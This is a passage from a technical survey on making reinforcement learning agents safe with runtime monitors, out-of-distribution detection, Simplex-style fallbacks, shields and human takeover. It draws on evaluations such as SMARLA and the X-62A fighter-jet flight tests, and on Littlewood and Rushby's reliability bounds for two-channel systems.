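| DEXTER | 0.905 | 21% | 46 | 18 ms |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 35% | 27 | 2.9 µs |
| Distance from normal states | 0.827 | 39% | 53 | 0.04 µs |

ACTI came first of the fifteen, but its central idea, the backward model, gave it no advantage. When Mittag and colleagues removed the backward model and kept everything else, the AUROC did not change significantly and alarms came about two steps sooner, and they recommend this simpler version. The gains came from averaging over 20 steps, which added 0.040 to the AUROC, from including the agent's action (0.010), and from comparing each score with the normal value for that point in the episode (0.009).

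That last adjustment points to a flaw in how earlier studies measured detection. Prediction errors tend to grow during an episode, even a normal one, so a study that compares steps after a fault with earlier steps of the same episode counts this drift as detection. When Mittag and colleagues applied fake fault labels to normal episodes, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, still appeared to detect faults. In an earlier evaluation by the same group, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 after correction. The AUROCs in the table avoid the problem by comparing each abnormal step with the same step of a matching normal episode. The tests of DEXTER and DEEDEE compared steps within an episode, but the faults began at random times, which reduces the effect. DEXTER passed the check with fake labels, but that check did not include DEEDEE.

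Even the corrected scores overstate how well detection would work in operation. The main comparison included only faults whose severity the researchers could control in all six tasks, which excluded delayed sensor readings. ACTI scored only about 0.68 on delayed readings in two tasks, because an old reading still looks normal. The detection delays are also based on a threshold that raises an alarm in about 5% of normal steps, or about 25 steps in a 500-step episode. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms would have to accept later warnings.

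### Whether detection prevents harm

All of these scores measure whether a detector can tell changed conditions from normal ones. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a detector's alarms also come in time to prevent accidents. The agent controlled a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. It received 25 numbers describing the gripper, the box and the target, and succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. The researchers ran 100 episodes with each of five changes: they doubled the box's size in each dimension, made it 20 times heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the edge of the table, or made it slide at 0.25 metres per second. They defined a dangerous event as the object falling to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

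They compared three detectors, fitted to 100 normal episodes. One measured the distance from the current state to the nearest normal state, one used a recurrent network to predict several steps ahead, and the third was PEDM. All three did well on AUROC, the usual measure, averaging 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90.

Haider and colleagues measured how early an alarm had to come by replaying every dangerous episode and stopping the arm one step before the fall, then two steps before, and so on until the object no longer fell dangerously. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before the last step at which stopping would have prevented a dangerous fall. They set the threshold so that 99% of normal steps raised no alarm. The last two columns of the table are for PEDM, the best of the three on average.

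| Change | Dangerous episodes out of 100 | Preventable by stopping | Average warning needed, steps | Timely alarms | Alarms in episodes without danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 12.6 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 18.9 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 16.3 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 12 | 11 | 9.9 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20.2 | 29% | 100% |

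On average, the nearest-state detector gave a timely alarm in 52% of dangerous episodes, the recurrent network in 55%, and PEDM in 65%. Their false-positive rates were 85%, 84% and 81%, respectively. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 therefore failed to give an alarm in time in at least a third of the dangerous episodes and stopped most of the harmless ones.

The percentages for timely alarms match whole numbers of episodes only if the total includes accidents that stopping the arm could not have prevented, such as 41 of the 68 accidents with the moving box. Of the 151 preventable accidents, PEDM seems to have given a timely alarm in 122, or about four in five. Most of the others involved the heavier box, where PEDM gave a timely alarm in 13 of 30. The box's weight affects the readings only once the arm tries to lift it, so there is little to detect beforehand.

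The false positives all occurred in changed conditions, so they do not measure how often the detectors would interrupt normal work, which could still be often. If 1% of normal steps raise an alarm and the alarms are independent, about 40% of normal 50-step episodes contain at least one, though fewer if alarms cluster. The false positives in changed conditions occurred because the detectors correctly detected the change. PEDM detected the larger box almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, so it raised an alarm in nearly every episode, including the 48 without a dangerous fall.

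These results come from one simulated task in which the only fallback was stopping the arm. A better fallback would change which accidents count as preventable, but the detectors would still be unable to distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones.

### Unfamiliar situations and unsafe ones

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that no improvement in detectors would solve this problem, because a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. Their evidence comes from image classifiers. In one example, a network correctly recognises a cat in a photograph far brighter than its training data, and an OOD monitor would reject the correct answer. In another, the network labels an ordinary picture of a frog as a ship, and the monitor would accept the mistake because the picture resembles the training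 data.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by telling it which images were unfamiliar, then tested it on 54 combinations of image sets and networks. The easiest case for the detector was images of objects from classes the network had never learned, because the network's answers to these are always wrong and should be rejected. Even there, in half of the combinations, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were instead blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by how many errors it catches.

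Both kinds of error matter more with reinforcement learning agents, because rejecting an action can interrupt a task and accepting one can cause a crash. All of the crashes of Zolfagharian's highway agent happened in the simulator where it had trained. An ideal OOD detector would have raised no alarm in most of them, because the conditions had not changed. Conversely, the robot arm still completed its task in 82 of 100 episodes with the heavier box.

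An out-of-distribution (OOD) alarm can be useful without predicting harm. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that safety claims hold only within the operating domain, so engineers need to know when the system has left it. Haider and colleagues similarly argue that OOD detection keeps the agent in conditions comparable to those in training, where engineers can reason about its safety. For example, if a robot arm has passed 30,000 tests with ordinary boxes, the limit those tests place on its failure rate does not apply to a box 20 times heavier. An alarm is then correct even if the arm lifts the box safely, because nobody has evidence that it will do so reliably. The alarm can also prompt engineers to revise the assurance case.

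This defence is sound, but it gives the detector a purpose other than preventing accidents, and that purpose is still hard to achieve. PEDM's low score on the heavier box still matters, because an agent could keep working outside its tested conditions without triggering an alarm. The training data also does not cover exactly the same situations as the operating domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a European car, for which a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but has few training images. A detector fitted to the training data may raise the same alarm for both, although the remedy for the first is to keep the car out of such places and the remedy for the second is more training and testing.

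A change in how often familiar situations occur can also invalidate test evidence, as in the earlier example of heavy traffic becoming more common. Each drive could still resemble drives from training, so a detector that checks drives one at a time would raise no alarm. To detect the change, engineers would have to measure how often each kind of traffic occurs over many drives and compare those frequencies with the operational profile used in testing.

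## Bringing the system to safety after an alarm

An alarm prevents a violation only if a safe action still exists and the system takes it in time. If a danger becomes detectable $t_{\text{left}}$ seconds before the violation it would cause, the fallback works only if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{switch}}+t_{\text{recover}}\le t_{\text{left}}$$

Detection time runs until the alarm, and switching time runs from the alarm until the fallback takes effect. Recovery time is how long the fallback must start before the violation would occur, and it can be shorter than the manoeuvre itself. A car at speed $v$ that brakes with constant deceleration $a$ stops in $v/a$ seconds and covers $v^2/2a$ metres. Without braking, it would cover that distance in $v/2a$ seconds, so its recovery time is $v/2a$.

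Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a stationary vehicle. The monitor takes 0.3 seconds to raise the alarm, the automatic brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, and the car then slows by 6 metres per second every second. The table gives the result and some variations. The two seconds for a human driver are an assumption.

| Situation | Detection (s) | Switching (s) | Recovery (s) | Total (s) | Gap needed (m) |
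|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking, dry road | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 90 |
| Automatic braking, wet road (half the deceleration) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 165 |
| Driver takes over, dry road | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 144 |
| Automatic braking, dry road, vehicle ahead moving at 20 m/s | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 13 |

If the stationary vehicle comes into view at 80 metres, the car reaches it in 2.7 seconds and cannot stop in time. Braking still reduces the impact speed from 30 to 11 metres per second, so a fallback can limit the harm even when it can't prevent the violation. The dry-road stop takes 2.7 seconds from the alarm. SMARLA's average highway warning, probably about three seconds, would be barely long enough, and its shortest warning would be too short.

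The condition can also serve as the alarm rule. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes an industrial robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. On a public road, the same rule would stop a car for nearly everything. A car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser can't tell them apart. The choice of fallback then depends on a neural network that interprets camera images, and that network can also be wrong.

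### A simple controller behind the complex one

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for control systems too complex to verify. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. At every step, the switch lets the complex controller's next command through only if the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. Aerospace engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance, and ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes it for aircraft.

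Engineers need a verified fallback, a model of how the system moves under it, and a set of states in which the system can stay safe indefinitely. The design is attractive for neural networks that nobody can verify because it requires no knowledge of the agent.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a precise version of the check. Let $h(x)$ be zero or more when state $x$ satisfies the safety limits, and let $h_b(x)$ be zero or more when $x$ belongs to the set in which the fallback can stay safe. If $\varphi_b(t,x)$ is the state that the fallback would reach after $t$ seconds, the safety margin is

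$$h_I(x)=\min\Big\{h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0\le t\le T}h\big(\varphi_b(t,x)\big)\Big\}$$

A state passes if $h_I(x)\ge 0$, which means that the fallback would reach its safe set within $T$ seconds and respect every limit on the way. For the car on a dry road, the fallback is full braking and the safe set contains the states in which the car has stopped short of the obstacle. If we ignore delays, the car needs 75 metres to stop, so a gap of 100 metres passes and a gap of 70 fails. A short horizon $T$ causes unnecessary interventions. With $T$ set to four seconds, for example, even the 100-metre gap would fail, because the car takes five seconds to stop.

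An error in the model can be more dangerous. If the engineers assume a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and the road allows only 5, a car that starts braking at the last permitted moment needs 90 metres to stop instead of 75. It hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second, even though every check passed. The guarantee also requires the system to start in a state that passes the check. If another car cuts in and leaves a 50-metre gap to a stopped vehicle, the simple controller can only reduce the damage by braking.

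Switching abruptly can also disturb a pilot or the task itself. Singletary and colleagues blend the two commands instead:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{agent}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{fallback}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the fallback's share $\lambda$ is 8% at a margin of 25, 61% at a margin of 5, and 100% at zero. Blending suits continuous commands such as a roll rate, but not an agent that chooses from a list of actions, because averaging "move left" and "move right" means driving straight on, possibly into the obstacle. The proof also assumes that the agent's command changes smoothly with the state, but a deep Q-network can jump from accelerating to braking when two Q-values cross.

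Singletary and colleagues tested the method on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 flown by the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and never crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The reported success rate of 100% therefore allows for small violations. In an earlier test, a quadrotor drone stopped from over 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a geofence.

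A pilot who is trying to break the limits is a demanding test of the filter, and the filter doesn't depend on who issues the commands. The result should therefore carry over to a learned controller to some extent, although an agent can change its commands faster than a pilot can. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined runtime assurance with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation, using a detailed model of the X-62A.

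### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield identifies which of the agent's actions are safe in each state and blocks the rest, so it doesn't need a separate fallback controller. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. Engineers compute a shield from a safety requirement written in temporal logic and a model of everything in the environment that affects safety (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, 2022).

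The computation treats the environment as an opponent that may make the worst possible move. It starts with the set of all states that satisfy the requirement, removes those in which every action could lead outside the set, and repeats the removal until the set stops changing. The shield allows only actions certain to lead to a remaining state.

Suppose a car on a grid moves zero to three squares per step towards a wall and can change its speed by at most one each step. It is moving at two squares per step and has four free squares ahead. If it accelerates, it moves three squares and has one left. Even if it then brakes, it moves two squares and hits the wall. The shield therefore blocks acceleration, although the next step alone would be harmless. It allows the car to keep the same speed because the car can still stop afterwards.

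A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so an agent with Q-values can take the remaining action with the highest value. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. This works even when a supplier exposes only the chosen action.

If the environment is partly random, every action may carry some risk. Probabilistic shields calculate each action's chance of satisfying the requirement and block actions whose chance is below a threshold. A fixed threshold might leave the agent with no permitted action in a very dangerous state. A threshold set relative to the safest available action always permits at least that action, but it may still be likely to cause a violation.

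The main difficulty is that a complete shield needs an answer for every state the agent can reach, which is impractical even for the highway agent. Könighofer and colleagues note that no algorithm can compute the least restrictive shield in general when states are continuous and dynamics are complex. Engineers can instead analyse only the next few steps while the agent is running. However, the method Könighofer and colleagues describe has no upper limit on computing time, so it suits a robot that can safely wait for an answer but not a car in traffic. Looking only a few steps ahead can also miss an action that makes a later accident unavoidable.

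A shield fails without warning if its model is wrong. An approach called Justified Speculative Control therefore checks whether the environment behaves as the safety proof assumes. If it doesn't, the proof no longer applies, and the agent is allowed to choose actions that the shield would have blocked. Measuring how far the system is from the modelled states can help guide it back to them, which lowers the risk but doesn't restore the safety guarantee.

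### Handing control to a person

A human fallback can handle situations that nobody modelled, but it has the longest switching time because the person has to notice the alarm, understand the situation and choose an action. In the car example, a two-second takeover adds 54 metres to the required gap. Someone who has watched a reliable system for hours may need longer, and the alarm may come when the agent has created a situation the person would never have got into.

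Engineers have to know how long a takeover takes under realistic conditions, and whether the controls and displays give the person taking over enough information. They can make the takeover easier by restricting what the agent may do. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly as wingman to another aircraft. The plan allowed only two aircraft, in daylight and without opponents. The team would plan and simulate each scenario beforehand, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over at any time.

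In air combat, there may be too little time for a human to take over. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told a defence forum in 2023 that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and that a person who tries to intervene will lose (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, 2024). He was talking about winning fights, but the same delay limits how well a pilot can prevent a collision.

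### Harm from the intervention itself

A needless emergency stop on a highway can cause a rear-end collision. SMARLA's most sensitive alarm rule raised false alarms in 4.9% of safe highway drives. At that rate, an agent that would crash once in 10,000 drives would make about 490 needless stops for every crash the monitor could prevent. Even a monitor that prevented all of those crashes would do more harm than good if more than one in 490 needless stops caused an equally serious crash. A gentler fallback, such as slowing down and increasing the distance to the car ahead, lowers this risk but takes longer to work.

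Control can also pass back and forth between the fallback and the agent or pilot. A highway agent that earns reward for speed may accelerate as soon as the fallback returns control, which triggers the next intervention. In the F-16 tests, the aircraft bounced gently up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot kept pushing against them. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the fallback more control, but chose to preserve the pilot's authority. Another remedy is to require a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it. For example, the fallback could take over when no spare braking distance remains and return control only when there are 20 metres to spare.

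An intervention may leave the agent in a state it never met in training. If the highway agent trained only in moving traffic, its Q-values for a standstill in the fast lane are guesses. Engineers can keep the shield or fallback active during training so that the agent learns from the states that follow an intervention. But an agent that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid the blocked actions, and its safety then depends on keeping the shield.

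The fallback can also create a hazard that its model doesn't cover. The model in the F-16 tests left out changes in airspeed, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest additional limits on the aircraft's pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

### Reinforcement learning agents in a fighter jet

The X-62A has also flown with reinforcement learning agents in control. In 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution programme to develop agents for dogfights, close-range fights between aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents learned through billions of simulations, which at first had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. An agent could therefore win in simulation with a manoeuvre that would break a real jet. The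 developers added structural limits before the live flights.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies involved, describes testing agents in detailed simulation, then with real aircraft hardware connected, and finally in supervised flight. The company expected its agents to win more than 90% of simulated fights they started on the offensive and to lose fewer than 10% of those they started on the defensive. In flight, the criteria for breaking off included descending below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

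*AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) explains that DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small drones before moving to a full-size jet. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the team skipped the drone stage and saved at least a year. In December 2022, agents from DARPA's programme and a related Air Force one flew the X-62A on 12 test flights against simulated opponents. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* states that the agents stayed within real airspace boundaries. DARPA reported no major problems but some unspecified differences from the simulations. Shield AI describes one problem in early flights, when the agent approached its target too aggressively. Test pilots suggested limiting the closing speed according to distance, and the engineers added this to the training.

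In September 2023, the agents flew against a human-piloted F-16. In an official Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) says that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose engagements in which the jets came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. The account doesn't make clear whether this was their closing speed, but if it was, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds.

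The aircraft mainly provided the protection against a bad command. Its safety system, which dates from the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. This is close to the Simplex design, with a person as the last stage. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a disconnection, things still seem to get worse for a moment before they slowly improve. He also said that the system kept the risk of every test no higher than that of a normal F-16 flight. Safety pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

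These accounts omit much of what an assessor would need, including how often the automatic system disconnected the agent, which may have happened even when the pilot never used the switch. They also omit how often an agent broke the altitude or separation limits, the total flying time, and the results of the collision avoidance tests. The outcomes of the dogfights are classified. Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights began. Even if all 21 had tested a single agent under the same conditions, a record without violations would only limit the violation rate to about 13% per flight. But the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the programme, so no single version has that much evidence.

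Reporting on the later flights has similar gaps. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin and students at the school trained agents to evade simulated missiles. They varied the simulated conditions at random, and only the best agents moved on to more realistic simulations. At least five agents then flew the X-62A on about six flights. Aerospace America reports that the crew took over whenever an agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety parameters, but not how often each happened. One agent banked right and pushed the nose down to turn left, lifting the crew out of their seats. The manoeuvre surprised them, but the magazine doesn't report that it broke any limit, so a monitor that checked only the limits might have allowed it.

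*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objected that the X-62A did not use real sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The first limitation has since eased. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 interceptions of a real T-38 jet over eight flights, in which an agent used data from an onboard infrared sensor to steer. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that, during the same period, the school tested stricter safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. The announcement doesn't state how often the rules were triggered or whether the aircraft ever exceeded a limit.

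## How much risk remains when testing and monitoring are combined

A monitored agent still causes harm when the monitor misses a failure, when the alarm comes too late, or when the fallback doesn't work. The fallback can also cause harm by acting when nothing was wrong. The expected harm per episode is the sum of these:

$$H=h_F\,p\,(1-d\,r)+h_N\,q$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent would fail if nothing intervened. When the agent would fail, $d$ is the probability of a timely alarm, and $r$ is the probability that the fallback prevents the failure after such an alarm. Needless interventions occur in a share $q$ of episodes. The average harm is $h_F$ for a failure and $h_N$ for a needless intervention.

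Testing estimates $p$, but lowers it only if engineers correct the failures it finds. The monitor determines $q$, and the monitor and the time the fallback needs together determine $d$. If the monitor catches 90% of failures in time and the fallback works in 90% of those cases, they prevent 81% of failures and 19% remain. Reducing failures tenfold requires both rates to be about 95%, and reducing them a hundredfold requires about 99.5%.

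### The highway agent with a monitor

The evaluation of SMARLA, the monitor that predicts violations from Q-values, provides some of these numbers. In the 1,000 highway drives that Zolfagharian and colleagues used for testing, the agent crashed 59 times and the monitor predicted 40 of the crashes. If a fallback had prevented all 40, 19 crashes would remain. If it had prevented 80% of them, 27 would remain. The table also shows the 95% confidence interval for the share of crashes predicted.

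| Fallback works after an alarm | Crashes left if the monitor catches 55% | 68% (observed) | 78% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 27 | 19 | 13 |
| 80% | 33 | 27 | 22 |
| 50% | 43 | 39 | 36 |

The monitor also raised 46 false alarms. With a fallback that works 80% of the time, it prevents 32 crashes and causes 46 needless interventions. This still reduces total harm unless a needless intervention does more than 70% as much harm as a crash. That limit is high because this agent crashes so often. It would be far lower for an agent that rarely crashed, as in the earlier example of needless emergency stops.

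The 40 and the 46 both come from the upper-bound alarm rule, but together they give an F1-score of about 76% rather than the reported 85%, so Zolfagharian and colleagues probably counted them differently. If the 40 leaves out crashes in which an alarm sounded and then stopped, the 19 is slightly too high.

A more serious problem is that the 40 alarms include some that came too late to help. They left between 1 and 11 steps before the crash, with an average of 3.07. Suppose the fallback needs three steps. If most of the alarms left exactly three, up to 37 of the 40 were early enough. But a handful of very early alarms and many with two steps left could produce the same average, and then only about 5 were early enough. Even if the fallback never fails when it has enough time, anywhere from 22 to 54 of the 59 crashes could remain.

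In Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, the monitor predicted every violation, so the remaining risk depends entirely on how early the warnings come and how well the fallback works. If the fallback worked 80% of the time, about 20 of the 99 violations in Cart-Pole and 26 of the 132 in Mountain Car would remain.

### The combination nobody tested

Zolfagharian and colleagues did not measure $r$ for any of the three tasks, because every episode continued after the alarm. They also did not measure how much the monitor adds once engineers have used testing to improve the agent. Zolfagharian presents STARLA and SMARLA as a "comprehensive framework" but evaluates them in separate chapters, so the benefit of using them together is an inference. Zolfagharian tests STARLA only on Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, and the two chapters probably use different Cart-Pole agents, since one agent broke the safety requirement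 in 33% of random episodes and the other in about 10%. The monitor learned from random episodes rather than from the failures that STARLA found.

The benefit of combining testing and monitoring depends on how many of the same failures the two methods catch. The monitor predicts 40 of the 59 highway crashes. Suppose the fallback prevents every crash that the monitor predicts, and engineers use testing to correct 40 of the 59, leaving 19. If the corrected crashes are a random selection, monitoring reduces the remaining 19 to about 6. If they are the same 40 that the monitor predicts, monitoring prevents none of the remaining 19. If they include all 19 that the monitor misses, no crashes remain after monitoring.

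The unfavourable case is plausible when testing and monitoring draw on similar runs. A monitor learns best to recognise the kinds of failure that appear often in its training data, and testers are likely to find and correct the same kinds first. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to compare four versions of the system: the original agent, the agent after testing and correction, and each of these with a monitor and a working fallback. All four would need to run from starting configurations sampled in the proportions that occur in use.

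### Situations that defeat both parts

The remaining risk is the agent's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the monitor misses. By step 15, SMARLA classified 97% of highway drives correctly, but it misclassified 32% of the drives that ended in a crash. The agent crashed in 5.9% of drives, and 19 crashes per 1,000 drives went undetected. Multiplying the crash rate by SMARLA's overall error rate of 3% would give only about two, because that error rate is an average over all drives, most of which were safe and easy to classify.

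The same problem arises when engineers measure each part on a broad set of dangerous situations and assume that the two fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the evidence against this assumption from conventional software. In several experiments, programs designed to differ from each other still didn't fail independently. If each of two such programs fails once in 1,000 runs, engineers can't conclude that both fail together only once in a million.

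The explanation is that some situations are harder than others for everyone. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that the agent fails in situation $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the probability that the monitor would miss a failure there. If the two fail independently within each situation, the probability that they fail together is

$$P(\text{both fail})=p_A\,p_B+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

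where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the averages of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ over all situations in use. The covariance is positive when the situations that are hard for the agent also tend to be hard for the monitor. The table gives an invented example in which one drive in ten is hard.

| Drives | Share of all drives | Agent fails | Monitor would miss a failure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% |
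| Hard | 10% | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| All | 100% | 0.59% | 4.9% | 0.20% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.029%, but the true rate is 0.20%, about seven times higher. The covariance accounts for the difference, and nearly all the undetected failures occur in difficult drives.

The covariance can also be negative. If the monitor works best where the agent is weakest, the product overstates the risk. Engineers can try to achieve this by giving the monitor different sensors or a different method. SMARLA works from the agent's own Q-values, so it has neither. If the network overestimates the value of accelerating towards a slower car, the agent accelerates and the monitor receives misleadingly high Q-values. The forest may have learned to recognise that pattern from earlier crashes, but it has no information about the road beyond the Q-values, which don't reflect cars outside the agent's range.

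Littlewood and Rushby note that engineers usually don't know the covariance and can't easily estimate it. Measuring it takes many cases in which both parts fail, and a good system rarely produces them.

### A monitor that might never fail

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance for one kind of system. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Britain with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults, and was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might plausibly believe that its design had no faults.

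They call such a system "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it will never fail in a way that breaks the critical safety requirements, however long it operates. Let $i_B$ be the probability that the simple system B is imperfect. The two together can fail only if the complex system A fails and B is imperfect, so

$$P(\text{system fails})\le P(A\text{ fails and }B\text{ is imperfect})=p_A\times i_B$$

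If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied here because imperfection is a property of B as a whole. A hard situation makes A more likely to fail, but it doesn't change whether B contains a fault. The bound also makes the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

A monitor that misses 1% of dangerous situations could still provide no protection, because the situations it misses could include all those in which the agent fails. If we know only the agent's and the monitor's failure rates, the lowest upper bound we can guarantee on the probability that both fail is the smaller of the two rates.

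The one-in-100,000 figure is also an average over all the monitors that the same development process might have produced. Out of 100 such monitors, 99 would never miss a failure, and one might miss all of them. If a company installs the same monitor in every vehicle, the real risk for its whole fleet is either zero or as high as one in 1,000.

### Doubts about the two probabilities

Assessors don't know $p_A$ or $i_B$ exactly, and their beliefs about the two can depend on each other. If the agent fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor may suspect that whoever built the monitor misunderstood it too. Multiplying the two estimates would then understate the remaining risk.

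Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability $C$ for faults common to both parts, such as a wrong requirement, and assuming that such a fault makes the system fail every time:

$$P(\text{system fails})\le C+(1-C)\,P_A\,P_B$$

$P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's average estimates of $p_A$ and $i_B$ when there is no common fault. With $C$ at one in 100,000, $P_A$ at one in 1,000 and $P_B$ at one in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. If the assessor could justify one in 10,000 for both $P_A$ and $P_B$, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000. Improving either part beyond a certain point therefore hardly changes what an assessor can claim. The inputs are also judgements rather than measurements, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience assigning probabilities of imperfection.

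They also describe a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that replaces these averages with confidence statements. An assessor who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below one in 10,000, and 90% sure that $i_B$ is too, can be 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The 5% and 10% doubts are added because, at worst, they don't overlap. The result doesn't limit how often the system could fail if the remaining 15% doubt turns out to be justified, so one in 100 million is not an average failure rate.

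Absolute perfection is a demanding claim even for simple software. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) extends the approach to "quasi-perfect" systems, whose failure probability is so small that it makes no practical difference, for example because a failure is very unlikely in the whole life of a fleet. A simple version of the argument shows that this weaker claim raises the bound only slightly. If a quasi-perfect monitor fails at most $\varepsilon$ of the time, both parts can't fail together more often than that, so the bound rises from $p_A i_B$ to at most $p_A i_B+\varepsilon$. The assessor must state beliefs about each part separately but doesn't have to say how they are related, which makes the result more conservative.

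### False activations

A monitor that can stop the system can also stop it needlessly. For a system that operates continuously, such as an aircraft or a self-driving car, Littlewood and Rushby bound the total risk per unit of time by

$$c_1\,(M_1+F_A P_{B1})+c_2\,(M_2+F_{B2}P_{B2})$$

The first part covers failures that the monitor misses. $F_A$ is the failure rate of the main system, $P_{B1}$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss failures, and $c_1$ is the cost of a missed failure. The second part covers false activations. $P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes them, $F_{B2}$ is their rate if it has such a fault, and $c_2$ is the cost of each. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the rates of missed failures and false activations caused by anything that the main system and the monitor share, such as a sensor.

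Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 hours, and both $P_{B1}$ and $P_{B2}$ are one in 1,000. If we ignore shared components, the bound on missed failures is one in 10 million hours. If tests show that a faulty monitor would raise a false alarm at most once in 1,000 hours, the bound on false activations is one in a million hours. False activations could then be ten times as common as missed failures. In that case, they would make up most of the risk unless each did less than a tenth as much harm as a missed failure.

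A monitor that follows its rule correctly can still act at the wrong moment if engineers gave it the wrong rule. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight on which a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft stalled and really did roll that fast, the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover.

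Designing a monitor to avoid false alarms can make it miss real problems. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks that supplied them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms, but it made the monitor depend on the computers it was meant to check. They argue that a better monitor would have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier.

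### Which monitors qualify

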